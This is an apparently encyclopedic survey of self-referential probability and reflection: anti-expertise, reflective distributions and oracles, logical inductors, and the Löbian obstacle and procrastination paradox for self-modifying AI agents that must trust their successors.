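An anti-expert about a sentence is someone whose opinion on it is reliably wrong. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can’t Believe I’m Stupid*, distinguish learning that your judgement does not track the truth well from learning that it tends to be wrong. They argue that the two call for very different responses, and prove limits on how mistaken you can reasonably think you are. They hold that it is never rational to believe that you are an anti-expert.

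A simple limit of this kind applies to anyone who has coherent credences and knows exactly what they are. Let x be your credence in φ, and let A be the claim that φ is true if and only if x is below 1/2.

- If x is at least 1/2, you are certain of that, so for you A amounts to "not φ". Your credence in A is 1 − x, which is at most 1/2.
- If x is below 1/2, you are certain of that too, so A amounts to φ. Your credence in A is x, which is below 1/2.

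You can therefore never be more than 50% confident of A. Alice can respect this limit by doubting A, but if φ is π, then A is a theorem of arithmetic, and doubting it would break the laws of probability.

Caie objects to Egan and Elga's view even where doubt is possible, because a person might have excellent evidence of their own anti-expertise, such as testimony from informants they trust. Caie calls the demand to ignore such evidence "ostrich rationality". The dissertation also gives a version of the paradox for all-or-nothing belief that doesn't require anyone to believe they are an anti-expert. Suppose a sentence expresses the proposition that Alpha does not believe what that same sentence expresses. If Alpha does not believe this proposition and is aware of that, then Alpha does believe it, because it is the proposition that Alpha does not believe it. If Alpha believes it and is aware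 of that, Alpha has contradictory beliefs.

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, gives a different objection, describing cases in which regarding themselves as anti-experts makes real people more rational.

### Coherence without exact self-knowledge

The proof of the 50% limit assumes that you are certain which side of 1/2 your credence is on. The reflective distribution of Christiano and his co-authors doesn't satisfy this assumption. It gives π a probability of exactly 1/2, but it assigns probability 1 only to the claim that this value lies within a margin of 1/2. It can therefore assign probability 1 to the equivalence that arithmetic proves and still obey the probability axioms.

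Caie had already pointed out in a 2011 dissertation that the paradox disappears if Alpha is certain only that its credence is within about 0.05 of the true value. As *How to express self-referential probability* notes, the 2013 theorem makes probabilism compatible with this kind of approximate introspection, and the margin can be as small as one likes. For a person, giving up certainty about the exact value of a credence seems a small loss, since few people could state their credences to even two decimal places.

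This answers Caie's argument from introspection but not the one from accuracy. By Caie's rule, no coherent credences are more accurate than the reflective credences of 1/2 in π and 1/2 in "not π", but these are still twice as inaccurate as the best incoherent credences.

With a threshold of 0.8 instead of 1/2, Caie's rule counts against the reflective distribution even when we compare it only with other coherent credences. The reflective probability of this liar sentence is 0.8, which makes the sentence false and gives an inaccuracy of 0.64. A credence of 0.79 would make it true and reduce the inaccuracy to about 0.04. But someone with credence 0.79 who knew it to within a thousandth would be certain that it was below 0.8, and therefore that the sentence was true, so their credence in the sentence should be 1. The rule favours a credence that a coherent person could have only if they didn't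 know they had it, which seems a better reason to reject the rule than to give up the laws of probability.

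## Computational relatives: reflective oracles and logical inductors

The fixed-point argument behind the reflective distribution also works for computer programs that query one another's behaviour, and this version has led to results about games and prediction. Logical induction, a separate approach, is inexact but provides an algorithm that a computer could run.

### Topological truth predicates

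Fallenstein wanted a mathematical model of a perfect Bayesian agent, which can work out everything that would happen in each world it thinks possible. The liar paradox is an obstacle when one of those worlds contains the agent itself, because an agent that could predict its own action could also do the opposite.

*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) replaces P(φ) with a function θ that takes two sentences and returns a number from 0 to 1. The sentences can contain a symbol for θ. The two sentences form a query if they meet two conditions.

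- No choice of θ makes both of them true.
- Whenever some θ makes one of them true, finitely many of θ's values, known to finite precision, are enough to guarantee this. (In topological terms, the functions that make the sentence true form an open set.)

θ is reflective if, for every query, θ(⌜φ⌝, ⌜ψ⌝) is 0 when φ is true and 1 when ψ is true. When neither is true, it can have any value.

For example, let φ be equivalent to θ(⌜φ⌝, ⌜ψ⌝) > 1/2, and let ψ be equivalent to θ(⌜φ⌝, ⌜ψ⌝) < 1/2. If φ were true, the value would have to be 0, which would make φ false. If ψ were true, the value would have to be 1, which would make ψ false. The value is therefore 1/2, and neither sentence is true.

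A sentence that does not mention θ always forms a query with its own negation, so θ gives its exact truth value. A liar sentence L equivalent to θ(⌜¬L⌝, ⌜L⌝) < 1/2 does not always form one. Its negation is equivalent to θ(⌜¬L⌝, ⌜L⌝) ≥ 1/2, which finite precision cannot establish if the value is exactly 1/2. In that case, reflection puts no condition on the pair.

Unlike the reflective distribution, θ is compatible with the ordinary numbers, because Fallenstein interprets the symbol as an actual function in a standard model of set theory. But reflection no longer covers every sentence, and the existence proof assumes an axiom beyond ZFC.

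Christiano liked the model but worried that few people would follow it in this form. In a comment, he suggested replacing sentences with programs that can consult an oracle. He had discussed this idea with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano developed it in *Reflective Oracles*.

### What a reflective oracle answers

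An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, including some that no program could answer alone. A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can toss coins and consult the oracle. A reflective oracle takes such a machine M and a rational number p, and answers the question "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?"

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
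- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability equals p, it may answer at random, with any fixed chance of a yes.

M can query the same oracle, so the oracle's answers affect the facts the oracle has to report. Let D be a machine that queries the oracle on whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. D can refer to itself because Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own source code.

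| Probability that D outputs 1 | Required answer | What D then does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 1/2 | yes | always outputs 0 |
| below 1/2 | no | always outputs 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | either | outputs 1 half the time, if the oracle says yes half the time |

Only the last row is consistent. If D queries the oracle at 0.3 instead, it must output 1 with probability 0.3, so the oracle returns yes with probability 0.7. These probabilities match those for the liar sentence with threshold 0.3. A machine that queries the oracle about itself at 1/2 and outputs the answer unchanged, rather than reversed, behaves like the truth-teller H and can output 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1.

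Threshold 1 was the hardest case for the reflective distribution, which had to assign probability 1 to a false statement about its own values. If D queries the oracle about whether D outputs 1 with probability greater than 1, the oracle always answers no and D always outputs 1. The oracle's answer is not false, because *Reflective Oracles* interprets no as "at most the threshold p" and yes as "at least p".

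If M might run forever, the oracle must treat the probability of not halting as if it were divided between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle can take the probability of output 1 to be any number from 0.2 to 0.5, but must use the same number for every threshold.

### The existence proof, translated

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses the same infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem as the logical proof, whose other parts have computational counterparts.

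| Reflective distribution | Reflective oracle |
| --- | --- |
| a probability for each sentence | a probability of output 1 for each machine, and a probability of a yes for each question |
| the laws of probability | rules for a single step of computation |
| if P(φ) is strictly between a and b, the new distribution is certain of this | if M's probability is strictly above or below p, the new oracle answers correctly |
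| the compactness theorem shows that a suitable new distribution exists | one can write down suitable new values directly |
| the diagonal lemma | Kleene's recursion theorem |

The rules in the second row treat a machine after one step as a new machine. A machine about to toss a fair coin gets the average of the probabilities of the two machines it could become. A machine about to consult the oracle gets a similar average, weighted by the chance that the oracle answers yes. A machine that has halted gets probability 1 if its output is 1 and probability 0 if its output is 0. At a fixed point, induction on the number of steps shows that these values are the true output probabilities of all machines that are certain to halt with output 0 or 1.

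The graph of the map is closed for the same reason as before. The proof doesn't use theories or models, so the problem of nonstandard numbers doesn't arise.

### Players as ordinary programs

Classical game theory starts with a list of players who are separate from the rest of the world. *Reflective Oracles* instead models the whole world as one oracle machine, with the players as programs inside it.

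Suppose an agent must choose between actions 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ on a scale from 0 to 1. It can't calculate these by simulating the world, since the world may contain other agents that are simulating it. Instead, it describes a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. The agent takes action 1 if the oracle answers yes and action 0 if it answers no. For example, if u₀ = 0.8 and u₁ = 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the better action, 0. If the utilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent acts at random too.

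When several such agents play a game, their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective about the questions they ask. Every Nash equilibrium of the game also arises from some reflective oracle. As a partial converse, given n questions about machines that each consult the oracle at most B times, and only about those same questions, one can construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria provide correct answers to all n questions.

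The theorem does not explain why players should settle on one equilibrium rather than another, because the oracle determines which one they play. It also does not guarantee a good outcome, and Fallenstein acknowledged that two identical agents of this kind would defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Self-confirming answers can also mislead a single agent, as in the procrastination paradox, where an agent keeps leaving a task to its later self.

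### Predictors that can model their equals

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of predicting a sequence of bits. It averages the predictions of every program that could be producing the sequence, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, uses a similar weighted average to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Both consider only environments that a program could produce, but neither is itself computable, so AIXI can't consider an environment that contains another AIXI.

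Reflective oracles remove this limit. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) took as hypotheses all environments that a machine with a given reflective oracle can produce, and showed that a Bayesian mixture of them is also such an environment. Updating the mixture's weights requires its own past probabilities, but these concern only shorter histories, so the definition is not circular. The agent that acts optimally according to the mixture is also a machine with the oracle, so an environment can contain other agents of the same kind.

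This bears on a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. They proved that Bayesian players of a repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each assigns positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the others' actual strategies. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

A small example is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with strategies that cooperate until some round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in this class. But adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, can make the best response fall outside the class. The strategies available to machines with a shared reflective oracle form a much larger class, which includes every computable strategy and still contains its own best responses.

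### Limit-computable play

The original existence proof gave no way to find a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues found one that is limit-computable. At stage k, the program that makes the guesses tries answers to the first k questions, with the probability of each yes rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps and rejects any set of answers that the results already contradict. If every extension of the current guess is rejected, the program backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program eventually stops revising its guess for that stage.

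They also found that Bayesian players can fail to reach equilibrium if they do not know which game they are playing. In their example, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time, so the second should change strategy. But each player's prior assigns high probability to never being rewarded again if they break the habit, so neither experiments. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The player picks an environment at random according to their current beliefs, acts optimally for it over some period, and then picks again.

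*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Taylor, gives fuller proofs and extends the oracles to machines with more than two possible outputs. Its main theorem is that for any number of players n, there are limit-computable strategies π₁, …, πₙ such that in every computable game, for each player i and each ε > 0, the probability that πᵢ is an ε-best response at time t tends to 1 as t grows. A strategy is an ε-best response if no other strategy would improve the player's result by ε or more, given the others' strategies. The players don't need to know the game, or even that other players exist.

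The 2016 paper had already stated this result. The 2025 paper adds a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, a repeated game in which Bayesian players know their own payoffs, and points out that the 2016 paper had not formulated or proved that case correctly.

Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no such class of strategies could exist. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomising strategy takes with at least some fixed probability. Strategies that use a reflective oracle violate this assumption. For example, one strategy does the opposite in round t of what the oracle predicts for the t-th machine on a list of all machines. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some machine on the list, so in some round it picks an action that the contrary strategy never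 takes in that round.

The least realistic assumption is that all players share one reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate people, though perhaps reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that predicts only itself. Wyeth and colleagues also show that a version of AIXI that predicts its own future actions, instead of planning them, can belong to the class of strategies it considers.

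In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025) take self-prediction further by describing agents whose hypotheses cover their own actions as well as their observations. The paper's oracle answers questions about a single predictor, such as "Given this history, is the probability that the next bit is 1 greater than p?" The predictor is a mixture of all the machines that use the oracle under certain restrictions. The researchers prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. As before, the oracle may randomise only when the probability equals p.

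| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for a single predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls to the oracle | unlimited | the machine must fix a limit before each output bit |
| Planning | any distance ahead | a fixed number of steps |
| Machines that never halt | the oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | they add nothing to the prediction |
| Agents with different priors | one oracle serves them all | the oracle depends on the prior |

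These agents can also cooperate with an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they treat their own choice as evidence about the copy's choice. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* consider only what their choice causes, so the difference comes from the decision theory rather than the treatment of self-reference.

### Logical inductors

No program can compute a reflective distribution or a reflective oracle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a program that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. The paper calls these probabilities prices because it defines a logical inductor using an imaginary market. Let Pₙ(φ) be the price of the sentence φ on day n. The prices can violate the laws of probability on any given day, but they converge to a coherent distribution, P∞.

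Because the prices come from a program, arithmetic can already describe them, and the language needs no new symbol. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), an abridged account of the same work, states how well a logical inductor knows its own current prices. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and intervals from aₙ to bₙ that a program can generate efficiently, along with efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

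- if Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the statement that it lies in the interval has a price above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval by at least δₙ, that statement has a price below εₙ.

This is an approximate version of exact reflection that works in both directions. It avoids the contradiction because it requires nothing when the price is within δₙ of an endpoint.

For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a liar sentence χₙ equivalent to Pₙ(χₙ) < p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. As n grows, Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p. The 2017 paper compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. As with Alice's promotion, confidence in either answer makes that answer wrong, so your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the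 scanner will show a value below it.

The uncertainty about χₙ is temporary, whereas the reflective distribution permanently gives its liar sentence probability 0.3. A finite calculation determines Pₙ(χₙ), so the theory eventually proves or refutes χₙ, and the probability of χₙ moves to 1 or 0 on later days.

This self-knowledge does not carry over to the limit. According to *Logical Induction*, P∞ is limit-computable and gives probability 1 only to theorems. Because P∞ is limit-computable, arithmetic can define it and has a sentence G∞ equivalent to "P∞ gives G∞ a probability below 1". If the inductor's theory is sound, it cannot prove G∞, because P∞ would then give G∞ probability 1 and G∞ would be false. Since G∞ is not a theorem, its probability is below 1, so it is true. Open-interval reflection would force that probability to be 1, so P∞ does not satisfy it for its own definition.

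### What is exact and what a program can compute

| | Reflective distribution | Reflective oracle | Logical inductor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liar with threshold p | probability exactly p | output probability exactly p | price converges to p |
| Laws of probability | exact for all sentences | exact for the outputs of machines that halt | only in the limit |
| Knowledge of its own values | any open interval around the value | correct answers at every threshold except the value itself | within a margin that shrinks to 0 |
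| Computability | some are limit-computable | some are limit-computable | computable every day |

Leike and colleagues proved that no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If such a machine existed, it would work with the limit-computable oracle too. A machine could then use the solution to calculate how that oracle would answer a question about the machine itself, instead of querying it, and do the opposite. Its output would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to predict it correctly, which is a contradiction.

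Logical inductors are far from practical. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and that they have only poor bounds on how fast its prices converge. As with the limit-computable constructions, there is no way to tell how close the values are to their limit, here P∞, on a given day. The algorithm's advantage is that its guarantees about self-knowledge apply to the daily prices, which a program can compute.

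## The intended use in agents that trust themselves

Christiano and his co-authors hoped that the reflective distribution would let an AI system rely on the conclusions of its successors, or of its own later self, without moving to a weaker standard of reasoning each time.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the kind of agent that runs into trouble. It has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a program called the suggester that looks for something better. The agent does not trust the suggester, so each suggestion must come with a proof, in some theory T, that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise.

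Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. But suppose the suggested action is to build a successor of the same design. The agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will take either its own fallback action or an action it has proved to be at least as good. To conclude that such an action is in fact at least as good, the agent must infer that what the successor has proved is true, and that inference is soundness reflection for the successor's theory.

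Löb's theorem rules this out if the successor also uses T. If T could prove "if T proves that this action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is" for every action, it would already prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst option available. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent that leaves its own code unchanged still faces it, because its later self is also a successor that uses T.

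The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus soundness reflection for Tₙ. For example, a parent that uses T₇ might consider building a child that uses T₆.

1. T₇ proves, from the child's code, that the child will take either its fallback action or some action that T₆ proves to be at least as good.
2. T₇ has the axiom that if T₆ proves an action to be at least as good as the child's fallback, then it is.
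3. T₇ therefore proves that the child will do at least as well as the child's fallback.
4. If T₇ also proves that the child's fallback is at least as good as the parent's, the parent has the proof it needs and can build the child.

The child can build a grandchild that uses T₅ in the same way, but after seven steps the theory is ZFC and the argument no longer works. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones this.

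The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. The machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that the best possible action is worth taking. The machine therefore cannot rule out that continuing unchanged would lead it to the best possible action by accident. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any rewrite to be strictly better.

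### What probabilities were supposed to add

A reflective distribution P avoids Löb's theorem for individual sentences. For each φ, P assigns probability at least 0.99 to the conditional "if φ has probability at least 0.99, then φ". An agent that acts on P might therefore trust a successor that uses the same P, with no loss of strength.

When Yudkowsky announced the result, nobody had worked through an example of a self-modifying agent that used P. He wrote that the obstacle would not be resolved until someone had done so with a computably specified version of P.

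An agent also needs a general statement about its successor's probabilities, not just statements about individual sentences, because it usually cannot foresee which sentences the successor will act on. P assigns probability 0 to the obvious candidate, the statement that P is coherent and satisfies open-interval reflection, so the agent would have to reject the principle that was supposed to justify its trust.

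### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor causes a different problem. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each time step, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so waiting is safe. Every later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

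This reasoning leads to a theorem about chains of trust. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be theories that extend PA, listed by some program, where each proves soundness reflection for the next. Agent n uses Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some agent after n will press it. The diagonal lemma lets us write this rule in arithmetic.

1. Reason in Tₙ. If agent n + 1 presses the button, then some agent after n presses it.
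2. If agent n + 1 does not press it, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 will. By soundness reflection for Tₙ₊₁, this is true, so again some agent after n presses the button.
3. Tₙ therefore proves that some agent after n presses the button. This holds for every n, so no agent presses it.
4. PA can verify each of these proofs. It therefore proves that agent 0 does not press the button, that agent 1 does not, and so on. T₀ proves all of this too, and also proves that some agent presses the button.

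T₀ is therefore ω-inconsistent, and so is every later theory in the chain, by the same argument. If the theories are consistent, they have only nonstandard models, in which the agent that presses the button has a number larger than every standard natural number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed a consistent chain of this kind, but the theorem shows that no such chain can be sound.

An agent that uses ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox because it cannot prove that its later self's conclusions are true. It has no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe this inability, the Löbian obstacle, as how ZFC solves the paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

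According to Fallenstein and Soares, the 2013 system brings it back. This can happen when agent n presses the button if and only if P gives a probability below 1 to Later(n), the sentence "some agent after n presses the button".

- If P(Later(n + 1)) is below 1, then by reflection P is certain that it is below 1, and so P is certain that agent n + 1 presses the button. Hence P(Later(n)) = 1.
- If P(Later(n + 1)) is 1, then P(Later(n)) is also 1, because Later(n + 1) implies Later(n).

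So P(Later(n)) = 1 for every n, and no agent that follows the rule presses the button. Lowering the threshold for waiting from certainty to 0.99 doesn't help, because by the same two cases P(Later(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and again nobody presses the button.

### The same failure with reflective oracles

Reflective oracles allow the same outcome without requiring nonstandard numbers. Let Aᵢ be the program of agent i, which outputs 1 if the agent presses the button. Let Bᵢ be a program meant to output 1 if agent i or any later agent presses it.

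Aᵢ queries the oracle about Bᵢ₊₁ at threshold 1 and presses the button if the answer is no. The oracle must answer no if Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability below 1, but it may give either answer if the probability is 1. Aᵢ's rule is reasonable for an agent that does not care about delay, because pressing the button guarantees success and waiting is equally good only if later success is certain.

Running Bᵢ₊₁ would never finish, because that program would run Bᵢ₊₂, and so on. Bᵢ therefore uses the oracle to find the probability that Aᵢ or Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1, one binary digit at a time. After each digit, it tosses a coin to decide whether to output that digit and stop. The first digit becomes the output with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so Bᵢ outputs 1 with exactly the probability found using the oracle.

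Suppose some Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability below 1. Bᵢ₊₁ is no more likely to output 1 than Bᵢ, so its probability is below 1 too. The oracle must then answer no to Aᵢ, so Aᵢ presses the button. But then Bᵢ outputs 1 with certainty, which contradicts the assumption.

Every Bᵢ therefore outputs 1 with certainty. Each agent's query is then exactly at the threshold, so the oracle may answer yes every time. If it does, no agent presses the button, although every Bᵢ predicts that one will. Each prediction depends on the next, and the chain continues forever without reaching an actual press that would make the predictions true.

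### Do infinite cases matter?

In a discussion of the oracle version, one commenter compared the paradox to a recursive definition without a base case. With only finitely many agents, the last one knows that nobody comes after it and presses the button if nobody else has. Another participant found the paradox hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem unlikely and many systems of reasoning fail in them.

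A reply attributed to Soares is that people can see at once, even in the infinite case, that someone has to press the button. A formal theory that doesn't include this insight has not captured human reasoning, which is a reason to have less confidence in an AI that relies on the theory. Jessica Taylor answered that an infinite sequence of AIs, each trusting the next, would solve the successor problem if it worked, but that such a system proves the button will be pressed when it never is.

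The objection to infinite cases is reasonable for the button example. It is weaker against the theorem about chains of theories, because those theories prove false statements about the ordinary numbers whether or not anyone builds infinitely many agents.

Fallenstein suggested restricting agents to continuous utility functions, for which actions in the distant future make little difference. For example, suppose pressing the button k steps from now is worth 0.99ᵏ. Pressing it now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99, whatever the oracle predicts, so the agent presses it immediately. The original goal was not continuous, because the agent got full utility for pressing the button after any finite delay but none if it never pressed it.

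Requiring a continuous utility function solves the button problem but excludes some goals that people may have. Taylor asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies out could last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasts forever. Anyone who answers no has a discontinuous utility function.

### Five, or probably ten

Gary Drescher found a problem that involves only one choice in the discussion of the 2013 draft. Let G be the probabilistic liar with threshold 0.1, so that P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5. A is worth 9 on average, so it is clearly better than B.

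But suppose the agent calculates the expected payoff of each option conditional on choosing it. Drescher described a coherent and reflective P that assigns probability 1 to the agent choosing B. A then has probability 0, so the actual P does not determine the probability of G given A. In the agent's own language, the symbol P may still give A a positive infinitesimal probability. The conditional probability of G is then a ratio of two infinitesimals, which reflection does not determine. If the agent is certain that the ratio is above 1/2, A seems to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B, as P predicted.

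Fallenstein had run into similar problems and explained that the reflection principle need not hold conditional on an action with probability 0. Requiring it to hold there would also cause a problem, because the agent has to evaluate actions it will not take by imagining a world in which it takes them. If reflection held in that world, the agent there would see that the action was not the best one and would not take it.

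Fallenstein proposed calculating the expected payoff of each action directly, without conditioning on the agent's choosing it. This gives A its correct value of 9. Drescher's example shows that a reflective agent also needs a suitable decision theory. It does not contradict the 2013 theorem, and Drescher acknowledged that nobody had claimed coherence and reflection were enough for good decisions.

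### Sound chains for a limited class of goals

Christiano and Fallenstein made more progress with proofs at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a chain in which each theory trusts the next on only some questions. Tₙ consists of PA and the axiom

"if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

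If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify by direct calculation that any particular n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. PA cannot prove that no n codes such a proof, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent.

The proof that the chain itself is consistent uses ZFC's inability to prove its own consistency.

1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent.
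2. ZFC therefore proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
3. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.
4. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because each one's predecessor proves that it is. The extra axioms are then all true, so the theories are sound.

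A consistent theory can be trusted when it proves that every number has some property a program can check. If such a claim were false, Tₙ₊₁ could verify a counterexample, so it could not prove the claim without contradicting itself. An agent that uses Tₙ can therefore trust its successor about a goal like "the world is never destroyed", as long as a program could check this for each time step. The argument does not cover "the button is eventually pressed", so the paradox does not arise.

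One critic doubted that chains of theories are useful, because one can combine any sequence of theories that a program can list into a single theory. Fallenstein replied that the combined theory is T₀, since each theory in the chain proves everything that the next one does, but that the chain is still useful. An agent using T₀ can justify building an agent that uses T₁, but not another that uses T₀. The loss of strength is also limited. From some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, because ordinals cannot decrease forever.

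Fallenstein and Soares extended the idea to agents that maximise a discounted sum of utilities. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every pair of cut-off times, the utility of A up to its cut-off, plus the most A could still gain afterwards, is at least the utility of B up to its own cut-off. If a program can calculate these quantities as rational numbers, this is again a claim about all numbers, and a program can check each case. Such agents can justify an unlimited series of rewrites, which is the best positive result so far for agents that rely on proofs.

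### Trust without proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. They ask when such an agent has no incentive to modify its later self. The design of an agent with no such incentive is said to "tile", like a pattern repeating across a floor.

Their main theorem is about a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent responds to each observation with the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. A self-modifying action forces one particular response to one later observation. By the theorem, the agent never strictly prefers such an action if the following assumptions hold.

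- The environment responds only to the agent's behaviour, so forcing a response has the same value as giving that response without being forced.
- The later action that seems best by itself is also the best one to combine with the present action.
- The agent knows the rule by which it will choose later, although it may not know what it will choose.
- The expected utility of "I will later take whichever action is best" is at least as high as the expected utility of the best action when the agent knows which one it is.

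Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

The assumptions also involve the agent's expectations about its own expectations, so its probability distribution must be able to describe itself. Demski and colleagues think that the 2013 framework could make this part of the theorem rigorous, but note that the framework is not computationally feasible. They hope to use logical induction instead, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent bases its decisions on its early probabilities. At any time, the inductor also has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a description of its later probabilities would be far longer than any of those sentences. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat deals with the length problem,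 but a tiling theorem for such agents is still a conjecture.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the assumption about future choices. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, then no self-modification can seem more than ε better than the best ordinary action. The incentive to self-modify disappears only if this error shrinks to 0 as the agent learns, uniformly across all the later decisions it could modify. The result does not guarantee this.

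In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that systems able to modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification. Amin thinks progress in program verification and large language models makes this idea worth revisiting. If the proof checker never changes, Löb's theorem need not be an obstacle, because people can justify the checker from outside the system. One commenter on plans for further tiling research suggested a similar compromise, in which an AI can become very capable while the top level of its learning algorithm stays fixed. Such compromises may be enough for many systems, but they do not cover an AI that also replaces the part of itself that judges its successors.
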